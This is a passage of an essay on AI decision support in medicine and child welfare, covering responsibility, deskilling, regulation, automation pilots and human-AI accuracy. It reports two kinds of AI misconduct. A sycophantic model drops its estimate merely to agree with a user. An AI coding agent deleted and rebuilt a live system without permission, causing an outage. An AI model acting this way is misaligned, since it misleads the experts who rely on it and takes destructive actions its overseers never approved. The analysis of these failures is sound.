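So far, the AI in these roles has been a classifier, which reports 85 percent whatever the radiologist thinks. A conversational model can change its answer when she replies. If she writes that the spot looks like scar tissue to her, the model may agree and lower its estimate. That would be reasonable if she had told it about the operation. If she only gave her opinion, the disagreement has disappeared without any new information about the patient. Researchers call this tendency to agree too readily sycophancy.

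Sycophancy causes trouble for every role that gives weight to the system's view. A radiologist who treats a sycophantic model as a peer will count her own opinion twice. If she treats it as an authority, she may stop checking because it has endorsed what she already thought. A model that never disagrees also cannot prompt anyone to look again. *Credible LLMs* requires that an adviser not tell people what they want to hear. Recording the model's answer before the radiologist gives hers is one partial safeguard.

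In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) suggest that the human and the AI should examine a decision's premises together. A premise here is an explicit claim that helps justify an action, and it is "load-bearing" if the action depends on it. Software outside the language model labels each premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected. It blocks an important action until every load-bearing premise is committed, unless the expert overrides the block and accepts a recorded risk.

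Their example is a physics teacher who plans to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85 percent on practice questions. The student cannot explain why the forces in Newton's third law are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The assistant marks the premise that good scores show understanding as contested, and proposes that the student teach the idea back.

In the radiologist's case, clearing the patient would depend on the premise that the spot is a scar. A scan from just after the operation could test this, because a scar should have been there already and should not have grown since. The model's agreement would not be enough to commit the premise, which requires evidence that meets a standard the expert has set. Jain and colleagues also separate disputes about facts from those about goals and standards of evidence. The radiologist might accept a 40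 percent chance of a tumour and still think a biopsy is wrong for a very frail patient. That would be a dispute about goals, which a confidence figure cannot settle.

The proposal is a position paper without experiments, but it makes testable predictions, such as fewer wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected recommendations. The software can act only on premises that someone has entered, and a model that tends to agree with its user may not raise the inconvenient ones. A busy radiologist might also get used to overriding the block.

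Quasi-partnership suits a conversational model better than a classifier, whose 85 percent figure comes from image patterns that do not break down into claims anyone could debate. The classifier's report can serve as evidence for or against a premise, as a blood test would. A radiologist with both systems could sensibly treat the classifier as an instrument with a known record, and the conversational model as an assistant that helps her find and test premises but whose agreement alone is weak evidence.

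People already vary the role in this way. In *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma interviewed 31 academics and found five kinds of relationship with AI, ranging from abstaining to letting it displace human authority. The relationship depended on the task, so the same system may have more than one role.

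## Who is responsible for a decision made with AI advice

Dorsch and Deroy hold that AI advice is often part of the final decision, which makes the decision in some sense collective. They also hold that only humans can answer for it, because a machine has no awareness of right and wrong. These two claims are hard to combine. When a call screener defers to a tool whose output contradicts her judgment, she reaches a decision she would not have reached alone, based on a calculation she did not make and usually cannot check. If the decision is a mistake, the tool cannot answer for its part in it, so either she answers for that part too, or someone who was not present does, or nobody does.

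Peleška and Krutský present quasi-partnership as a way for professionals to use AI "without ceding human responsibility". A professional keeps formal responsibility simply by signing the decision, but it may still be unfair to blame her for it.

### When blame is fair

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions for culpability. A screener who makes an honest mistake does not intend harm, so the other two conditions matter most. To be culpable, she must have been able to foresee that her decision might be wrong and to decide differently.

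Suppose a screener follows a low score and recommends against an investigation, and a baby is then hurt. She had control, because she could have recommended one. If nothing in the call or the file pointed to danger, she could not have foreseen the harm, and it would be unfair to blame her. But if the caller had described a baby left alone overnight, she had information that the tool lacked and failed to use it. The injury does not prove that the score was wrong, because a few children with low scores will be harmed even when a tool is perfectly calibrated.

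Another screener overrides a score of 19 because she thinks a custody dispute explains the repeated reports, but the score was right and the child is hurt. If she first confirmed that every report came from the father and that the child's school had no concerns, her decision was reasonable but mistaken. If she overrode the score because she never pays attention to the tool, she can be blamed.

An office that looks only at outcomes will miss this difference, and it may also teach its staff to defer. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the screener who deferred selectively made 18 mistakes. She and the tool were both wrong on ten calls, she wrongly deferred on three, and she wrongly overruled the tool on five. If her managers investigate only the overrides that went wrong, they will question her about those five calls. They won't question a colleague who always defers, even though that colleague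 will make 20 mistakes.

A third screener has two minutes per case, far too little time to search the records by hand, so she can do little more than read the score. She is free to disagree with it but has almost no way to tell when she should. Most of the blame for a missed error then belongs to whoever set the pace, though she should still act on anything alarming she notices. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) raises the same concern about doctors, whose reliance on AI under time pressure can reduce their power over the final decision and therefore their ability to take responsibility for it.

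The RCC template would help this screener. If the display lists a substance abuse charge as the fact the recommendation depends on, she can use her two minutes to check the charge. But the display would also make her easier to blame if she didn't check. Explanations therefore move some responsibility onto their readers, which is fair only if the readers have time to use them and the explanations are faithful. If the charge had played no part in the recommendation, she would have checked the wrong thing through no fault of her own, and the people who built the display should be held responsible.

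### Four responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people cannot adequately predict or control a machine that keeps learning. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is culpable for what they do.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this describes only one of four gaps, and that some of the causes are older than AI.

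| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it would be fair to blame for a harm | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
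| Active responsibility | Awareness of the duty to prevent harm, or the ability or motivation to fulfil it | A manager who looks only at the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias's argument hardly applies to the Allegheny tool, whose weights stay the same until its developers change them. A culpability gap could still arise through what political theorists call the problem of many hands. A clerk records a charge against the wrong man, the developers give such charges a large weight, the county sets a threshold, and a screener and a supervisor follow the result. Each contributes a little, and each could reasonably say that foreseeing the harm was not their job. Bureaucracies have always had this problem, but an opaque model makes it harder to trace who contributed what.

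In their account of the public accountability gap, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Zouridis and colleagues, who found that digital systems shift discretionary power from the officials who meet citizens to the programmers and analysts who design the process. In Allegheny, a score above 17 can trigger the high-risk protocol. Lowering that cut-off by one point would put about another five percent of referred children above it, affecting far more families than any one screener's judgement. A family that objects to the cut-off needs to know who chose it and why. The county has published several evaluations of its tool, so the gap is probably smaller there than in the US welfare systems that Virginia Eubanks described in 2018, where private contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

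Quasi-partnership helps most with moral accountability. A screener who has seen only a score can tell her supervisor only that it was 19. If she has seen which fact the score depended on, she can explain why she found that fact convincing, and the supervisor can disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard being asked for such explanations as valuable in itself, because people who expect to explain themselves tend to think harder about how their actions affect others.

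Not everyone thinks these gaps are a serious problem. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this as long as people took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for AI if its use lowered the total risk, kept the risk to each person as small as possible, and met a failure tolerance as strict as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes we already know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have established standards for bridges, whereas lawyers are still debating what counts as reasonable care with AI. This is a good reason not to dismiss the gaps yet, but it also suggests that the culpability gap would shrink if regulators and professional bodies wrote such standards for AI.

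### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may assign responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, points out in its summary that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

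*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had assigned an AI coding agent called Kiro to fix a defect in a service that reports customers' costs. The agent instead deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve changes made by human engineers, but it had not extended that rule to the agent.

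Medsker and Virmani conclude that the engineer took the blame for a failure that no human could have prevented. That is too strong, since someone could have restricted the permissions beforehand. But the decision to let an agent work without a second approval was not the engineer's alone, and calling the failure "user error" hides that.

Kiro acted without waiting for a human, whereas a decision support system leaves the last step to a person. This gives the person more control, but it also makes her a more convenient target, because her name is on every decision. Medsker and Virmani warn that organisations can use a mandatory human review as a liability shield. They think genuine oversight requires three things:

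- Information about why the system proposes something, what data it used and whether the action is reversible.
- Enough time to evaluate that information.
- Authority to refuse that the system itself enforces, so that it does not depend on a written policy.

Allegheny's supervisors clearly have the authority to overrule the tool, since they declined to follow 39 percent of the old "mandatory" labels. They have less information, because the display does not show which records produced the score. The RCC approach would give them much of that information, but not time or authority. If a county gave its screeners only two minutes per call, they could still become a crumple zone, even with an excellent RCC display.

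### Advice from laboratories and colleagues

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, because professionals have always been responsible for decisions based on advice they could not check. A doctor who treats a patient based on a blood test did not run the test, and she probably could not explain how the analyser works. The laboratory is responsible if it swapped two samples, but the doctor is still responsible for ordering the right test and for noticing if the result makes no sense for this patient.

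The reply shows that a person can be responsible for a decision without being responsible for every input. In *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, Babushkina (2025) describes that person's share of responsibility by moving the focus from actions to decisions. Babushkina argues that anyone who decides with AI must evaluate their reasons, including their reasons for believing the system's output. On this view, the screener is responsible for whether it was reasonable to believe the score, and she can meet that obligation even if the score turns out to be wrong.

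However, the doctor's position is fair only because people at the laboratory can answer for their part. She can phone them, they keep records of each sample, and they follow procedures an inspector can check. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, AI developers often protect their data and methods from competitors. A screener who doubts a score may also have nobody to ask about it.

A blood test also supplies one fact and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. A risk score largely overlaps with the screener's own judgement, so it is more like a second opinion from a colleague. A colleague can explain her opinion and share responsibility for it. The comparison with existing practice is therefore most useful as a demand on developers and employers to accept the responsibilities that laboratories and colleagues already have.

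### What collective accountability would change

The subtitle of Dorsch, Moll and Deroy's forthcoming paper mentions collective accountability, but the two papers that introduced quasi-partnership do not develop the idea. One natural version would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The developer would answer for the tool's accuracy, its calibration and the faithfulness of its explanations. The employer would answer for the choice of tool, the thresholds, the training and the workload. The professional would answer for how she used the advice in the case, including anything only she knew.

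Medsker and Virmani propose a similar division for AI agents. They think developers bear the responsibility closest to the harm, and that operators need protection from liability for failures they cannot prevent.

This would ease the tension in Dorsch and Deroy's account. The decision would still be collective, but the people who built and chose the tool would answer for its contribution. The screener would remain responsible for ignoring what the caller told her, while her employer would be responsible for the two-minute limit and the developer for a false explanation.

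Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use a theory of "meaningful human control" that spreads control across several people, including developers, managers, doctors and patients. The theory has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and software to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can really do and to recognise her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

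The custody disputes that raised some children's scores in Allegheny illustrate tracking. The developers responded with a new version of the tool, but that didn't help a screener who already had an angry parent on the phone. Even when a group has control over a tool, an individual member may not have it when they need it.

Sometimes everyone will do their part properly and a child will still be hurt. Nyholm and Lang discuss such cases for "black box" AI in healthcare, whose workings people cannot inspect. They argue that those involved should voluntarily take some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly blameworthy for, and that such AI is permissible if they do. People already do this elsewhere. A shop owner may apologise and pay when a shelf falls on a customer, even though she had it inspected the week before. A county could similarly explain to a family what had happened,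 pay for help, and review the tool.

This proposal is weak because it is voluntary. A developer facing a large potential bill has the most reason to decline, and the professional who met the family may feel the most pressure to accept. Calling everyone accountable without dividing the duties would also bring back the problem of many hands. Contracts and professional rules would have to divide those duties before anything goes wrong.

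### Do people still feel responsible?

Dividing responsibility fairly will not prevent many mistakes if professionals stop feeling that the decision is theirs. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Legal responsibility concerns repairing damage and moral responsibility concerns punishment, while a sense of responsibility involves thinking critically, in advance, about how one's actions may affect others. The article argues that companies' responsible AI programmes mostly deal with legal and moral responsibility.

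In a study of what influences drivers' decisions to take back control from a self-driving system, people who trusted the system more were less likely to maintain the awareness of their surroundings they would need to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a car. Yet their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency.

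The paper infers that many users may feel encouraged to shun their responsibility to intervene. The findings fit that explanation, but they would also fit if drivers were willing to intervene and did not notice that they needed to. People also do not always do what they intend to do. In addition, a driver has seconds to react, while a screener normally has longer.

Still, the result is a warning for any office that asks staff to confirm that they remain responsible for their decisions. People can sincerely agree with that statement while checking less than they used to. Managers would learn more by recording how often staff open the underlying records before accepting a recommendation, and whether they catch errors planted in test cases.

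### Loss of skill

Professionals also need skill to notice when advice is wrong, and using AI regularly might weaken that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The AI marks possible growths on the video while the doctor, an endoscopist, moves the camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

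The researchers compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out all 1,443 examinations.

| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
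| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 (p = 0.0089). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. HMP Global Learning Network reports that age and sex strongly affect the chance of finding an adenoma. In the researchers' statistical model, which included both, the odds of finding one were still 31 percent lower after the AI was introduced.

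Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the study's results the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection. The researchers did not assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so they had no comparison group that never used it. Seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the kinds of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

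Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may not be the right word, because experienced endoscopists probably wouldn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that the results suggest a negative effect on endoscopists' "behaviour". Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but patients would be no better off in the meantime.

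Doctors who are still learning may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later work, but only six endoscopists took part, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. AI may teach beginners what to look for and make experts less alert, but these two studies are too weak to establish either.

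An endoscopist who uses AI is still responsible for finding the growths that the software misses. If she searches less carefully, she is less able to catch its errors but remains formally just as responsible. She can hardly solve this alone, because her hospital decides when she uses the system. Under collective accountability, the hospital would have a duty to monitor how well she performs without AI and perhaps to schedule some sessions without it, although some patients might then get a worse examination.

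### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the companies that develop high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Constantino, in *Accountable AI*, argues that accountability depends on both. Three articles bear directly on AI advice:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
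- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.
- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

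The Act defines a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under their own authority, which is usually the hospital or agency rather than the individual employee. Dorsch and Moll acknowledge this definition but use the word for the individual professional. They base their case for better explanations on Article 13, but an agency could satisfy that article by keeping a thorough manual that its screeners never read. Article 14 supports the RCC approach better because it concerns what the people overseeing the system can understand and do.

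None of the three articles sets a minimum time per case. A lawyer could argue that "support" in Article 26 includes enough time, and that a person with two minutes per case cannot oversee anything effectively, but the courts have not settled this.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

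The Act's duties mainly concern what organisations must do before and during use, and do not settle who compensates someone after a harmful decision. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier to prove but, as Medsker and Virmani note, has withdrawn it. Injured people therefore still depend largely on general rules about negligence and defective products.

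A Canadian tribunal applied rules of that kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had relied on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and Air Canada refused to honour it. In Medsker and Virmani's account, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity for which it was not responsible. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

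Under the ruling, an organisation cannot escape responsibility simply by blaming the machine. But it was an easy case, with one customer, one wrong statement and a loss that was simple to calculate. No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal did not have to decide how to divide responsibility between an organisation and a professional who had accepted an AI's advice.

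## Support compared with replacement and full automation

Quasi-partnership is a theory about how AI can help a professional decide well. It does not show that she should be the one to decide. That depends partly on whether her involvement improves the decisions, and partly on reasons unrelated to accuracy for having a human decide.

### Four arrangements

Utah is testing how far it can reduce the human role in prescribing. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI handles renewals of about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewals. Utah has since approved other programmes, and together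 they illustrate most of the ways to divide decisions between people and machines.

- Advice on every case: a professional makes each decision after seeing the system's output. The Allegheny tool works this way, and so does Doctronic's pilot in its present phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.
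- Sorting: the system decides some cases and passes the rest to a professional. A second company, August AI, plans to do this with refills. According to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*, clinicians will review the first 250 refills beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. If regulators then let the pilot continue, clinicians will check at least 5 percent. Throughout, any case that raises a safety concern goes back to a clinician.
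- Automatic decision with human appeal: the output takes effect, but the person affected can ask a human to look again. Doctronic's refusals come close to this. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) explains that a patient whom the system turns down can get a free video consultation with a doctor. The Axios reporter tried to refill a prescription, got a refusal, and was transferred to one.
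- Full automation: the output takes effect with no human decision on the case. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It can tell a patient that she needs no referral without any clinician interpreting the image.

A third company with a pilot in Utah, Nolla Health of New York, plans to go further and automate first prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages. At first, a physician must approve each prescription before a pharmacy receives it. Once 100 patients have used the service, the AI will issue prescriptions by itself and a physician will review them weekly. After another 400 patients, the physician will check only a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. The second stage is already full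 automation, because a patient could start using the wrong cream days before a physician reviews the prescription.

A pilot program can move from advice to full automation while its managers truthfully report "physician oversight" throughout. Hirmiz distinguishes assistive AI from AI that substitutes for clinicians, but grants that the line is not always easy to draw. A fairly good test is whether a human decided the case before anything happened to the patient.

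The arrangements also miss different mistakes. An appeal corrects only errors that somebody notices and dislikes. A patient refused a safe drug will probably complain, but one given a dangerous renewal is less likely to, because she got what she asked for. In child welfare, a family could appeal against an unnecessary investigation, but a small child wrongly left at home could not. Sorting misses the system's errors in cases that don't trigger a referral.

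### The arithmetic of working together

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is the most practical reason to keep a human as the decision-maker, but it is harder to achieve than it sounds.

Suppose the question is yes or no. A professional alone is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 85 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

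$$0.80 \times 0.15 + 0.20 \times 0.85 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29$$

They are both right in 68 percent of cases and both wrong in 3 percent. If the professional accepts every answer they agree on, and picks the right side in a share *q* of their disagreements, then

$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = 0.68 + 0.29\,q$$

The pair beats the AI's 85 percent only if *q* is above 0.17/0.29, or 58.6 percent, which is the value she would get by always siding with the AI. If she tossed a coin in each disagreement, the pair would be right 82.5 percent of the time, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI.

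A more accurate AI makes her task harder. If the AI is 95 percent accurate, she and the AI disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of them. To do better than the AI alone, she has to pick the right side in more than 82.6 percent of these disagreements, which means finding the four cases where the AI is wrong without overruling it in many of the others.

Correlated errors make it harder still. Suppose the person and the 85 percent AI tend to err on the same cases, so that both are wrong 10 percent of the time instead of 3. They then disagree less often, and when they do, the AI is right in two cases out of three.

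| | AI 85%, independent errors | AI 85%, correlated errors | AI 95%, independent errors | AI 95%, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| They disagree | 29% | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| She must pick the right side in more than | 58.6% | 66.7% | 82.6% | 94.1% |
| Best the pair could do | 97% | 90% | 99% | 96% |

In the last column, even perfect judgement about when to overrule the AI would add only one percentage point. If she were also wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, she could add nothing.

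How correlated the two sides' errors are depends largely on whether they have different information. A call screener, unlike the Allegheny tool, has heard the caller. A doctor approving a Doctronic renewal is in a weaker position, because she works from information that the AI has gathered. If a hospital stopped a patient's tablets last week and he forgets to mention it, a record of past pharmacy purchases might still show the prescription as active, so the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal. Calling the patient's usual clinic might improve safety more than reviewing the same information again.

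The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than an unnecessary scan, a professional who catches a few tumours the AI missed may be worth having even when she lowers the share of correct answers. The calculation also assumes that the professional decides every case, which is not true when cases are sorted.

### What the trials found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

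The coin-tossing professional would produce this pattern. But the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding the AI tended to help where people were better, and adding people tended to hurt where the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when advice about it is wrong. Tasks that required a decision typically showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed gains.

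Another result is less favorable to Dorsch and Moll's proposal. Showing the system's explanation or confidence made no significant difference to how the human and AI together compared with the better of the two alone. This does not refute the proposal, because the experiments used many kinds of explanation and few would have matched the RCC template. But it does mean that the general practice of explaining AI output cannot be cited as support for the proposal.

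The experiments came out between 2020 and the middle of 2023, mostly before researchers had tested people working with capable language models. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with GPT-4 generally didn't copy its answers, though doing so could have brought them close to its score.

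A second trial found better results for doctors working with AI. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases that required deciding what to do next for a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Both trials favoured the model in one respect, because someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work. However, the trials used GPT-4, and its successors are considerably more capable. If doctors have not become correspondingly better at judging when to overrule them, the gap between the model alone and a doctor using it may have widened.

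The best evidence from real patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers.

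Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
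|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes no effect and a modest increase, so the result does not establish that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12 percent, as AusDoc's headline says. The researchers set out to show only that the AI procedure was no more than 20 percent worse, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just within that limit. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031).

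A radiologist with AI support did at least about as well as two radiologists, with much less work. This is a good result for using AI to sort mammograms and advise radiologists. But a human still read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show whether adding a radiologist improved on AI alone, which anyone deciding on full automation needs to know.

**Prescription renewals.** Doctronic's pilot provides a rough record of what doctors add to the system's recommendations. In its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91 percent of the time. The AI referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, and the reviewers thought 31 percent of those referrals were overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the first doctor would disagree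 with about 65 recommended renewals, and about 87 referrals would be judged overly cautious, for an overall agreement of 85 percent.

A second doctor then reviewed the contested renewals and mostly sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure from 91 to 97 percent. This count is lenient, because the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first ones approved, they would presumably have questioned some.

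According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other, which is a reasonable standard for routine work. But agreement doesn't establish that the AI is correct, the sample is small, and the reviewers work for Doctronic. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April for its immediate suspension.

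### Keeping someone answerable

If complementarity fails, a human decider might still be worth having because she, unlike a machine, can answer for the decision. The difficulties with holding her responsible also arise here, but replacement raises the new question of whether someone can be answerable for a case that no person decided.

The best objection is that nobody does. A company can accept liability for everything its system does, as a manufacturer does for its brakes. Williamson (2021) similarly suggests in *AI as Mediator* that people should worry less about AI "making decisions" and pay more attention to who commissioned the chain of action it is used in.

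Utah's pilot shows that a company can accept liability for its AI, but also that its terms of service can undermine this. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has acknowledged that the company and its physicians are liable for problems its AI causes. Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Those terms would have mattered much more to a harmed patient than whether a doctor had clicked "approve". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot.

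In Doctronic's later phases, the AI will decide by itself, but a company physician will still appear as the prescriber. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. If that clinician has never seen the case, a patient can learn from her name whom to blame but not who decided, so it would be more honest to name the company.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that only a human decider can secure compensation, but it is weaker against the demand for reasons. If a patient asks why she got this drug, a company can describe how its system works and show her the system's explanation, but it has no one who considered her case and can say why the decision seemed right.

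### Being owed a human decider

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that handing certain decisions to AI wrongs people even if the AI always reaches the conclusion a human expert would. The argument concerns high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those a judge owes a defendant or a doctor owes a patient.

Susienka's argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. A judge who sentences a man to life in prison ought to appreciate what that means for him, endorse the sentence as her own and tell him so. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. She argues that an AI system cannot bear this weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reads out the system's conclusion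 does not bear it either.

Susienka thinks people also lose something when they hand over the decisions. Because judges have to apply a law to the person in front of them, they keep asking whether the law is a good one. Citizens who leave such questions to machines may stop thinking of themselves as responsible for their society, a worry she takes from the philosopher John Dewey.

Susienka doubts that letting the AI decide, with a human able to override it, is an adequate compromise. The human would be under pressure to conform, especially if the system was meant to save time, and might mainly be there to take the blame. The arrangement would also keep her at a distance from the person affected. The objection fits a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals from a queue, but it is less convincing for Allegheny's supervisors, who often overruled the tool.

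Human experts reason from similar cases all the time. A doctor who learns that 40 percent of patients with a certain scan have a tumour, for example, has a good reason to examine a patient with that scan further. Susienka therefore overreaches in writing that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that a person deserves a judgement about her own case and not a report on people who resemble her. The defensible claim is that a person is wronged when nobody is willing to hear what makes her case different, which can also happen when a human decides.

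The most serious objection is that respect of this kind can make decisions less accurate, which harms the people it is meant to honour. Suppose an AI alone is right about 95 of 100 patients, and a doctor who makes up her own mind with its help is right about 90. If the doctor decides, five more patients get the wrong treatment. Some of them might reasonably say that respect for their dignity should have included getting the diagnosis right. The doctor could avoid these extra errors by always agreeing with the AI, but then she would only be reporting its output.

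Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone who has faced biased courts may prefer an AI judge. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with public deliberation to settle which ones. A right that people can waive is much easier to defend than a ban. It would allow the system to decide unless the person asks for a human, provided that the human has the time and authority to reach a different conclusion.

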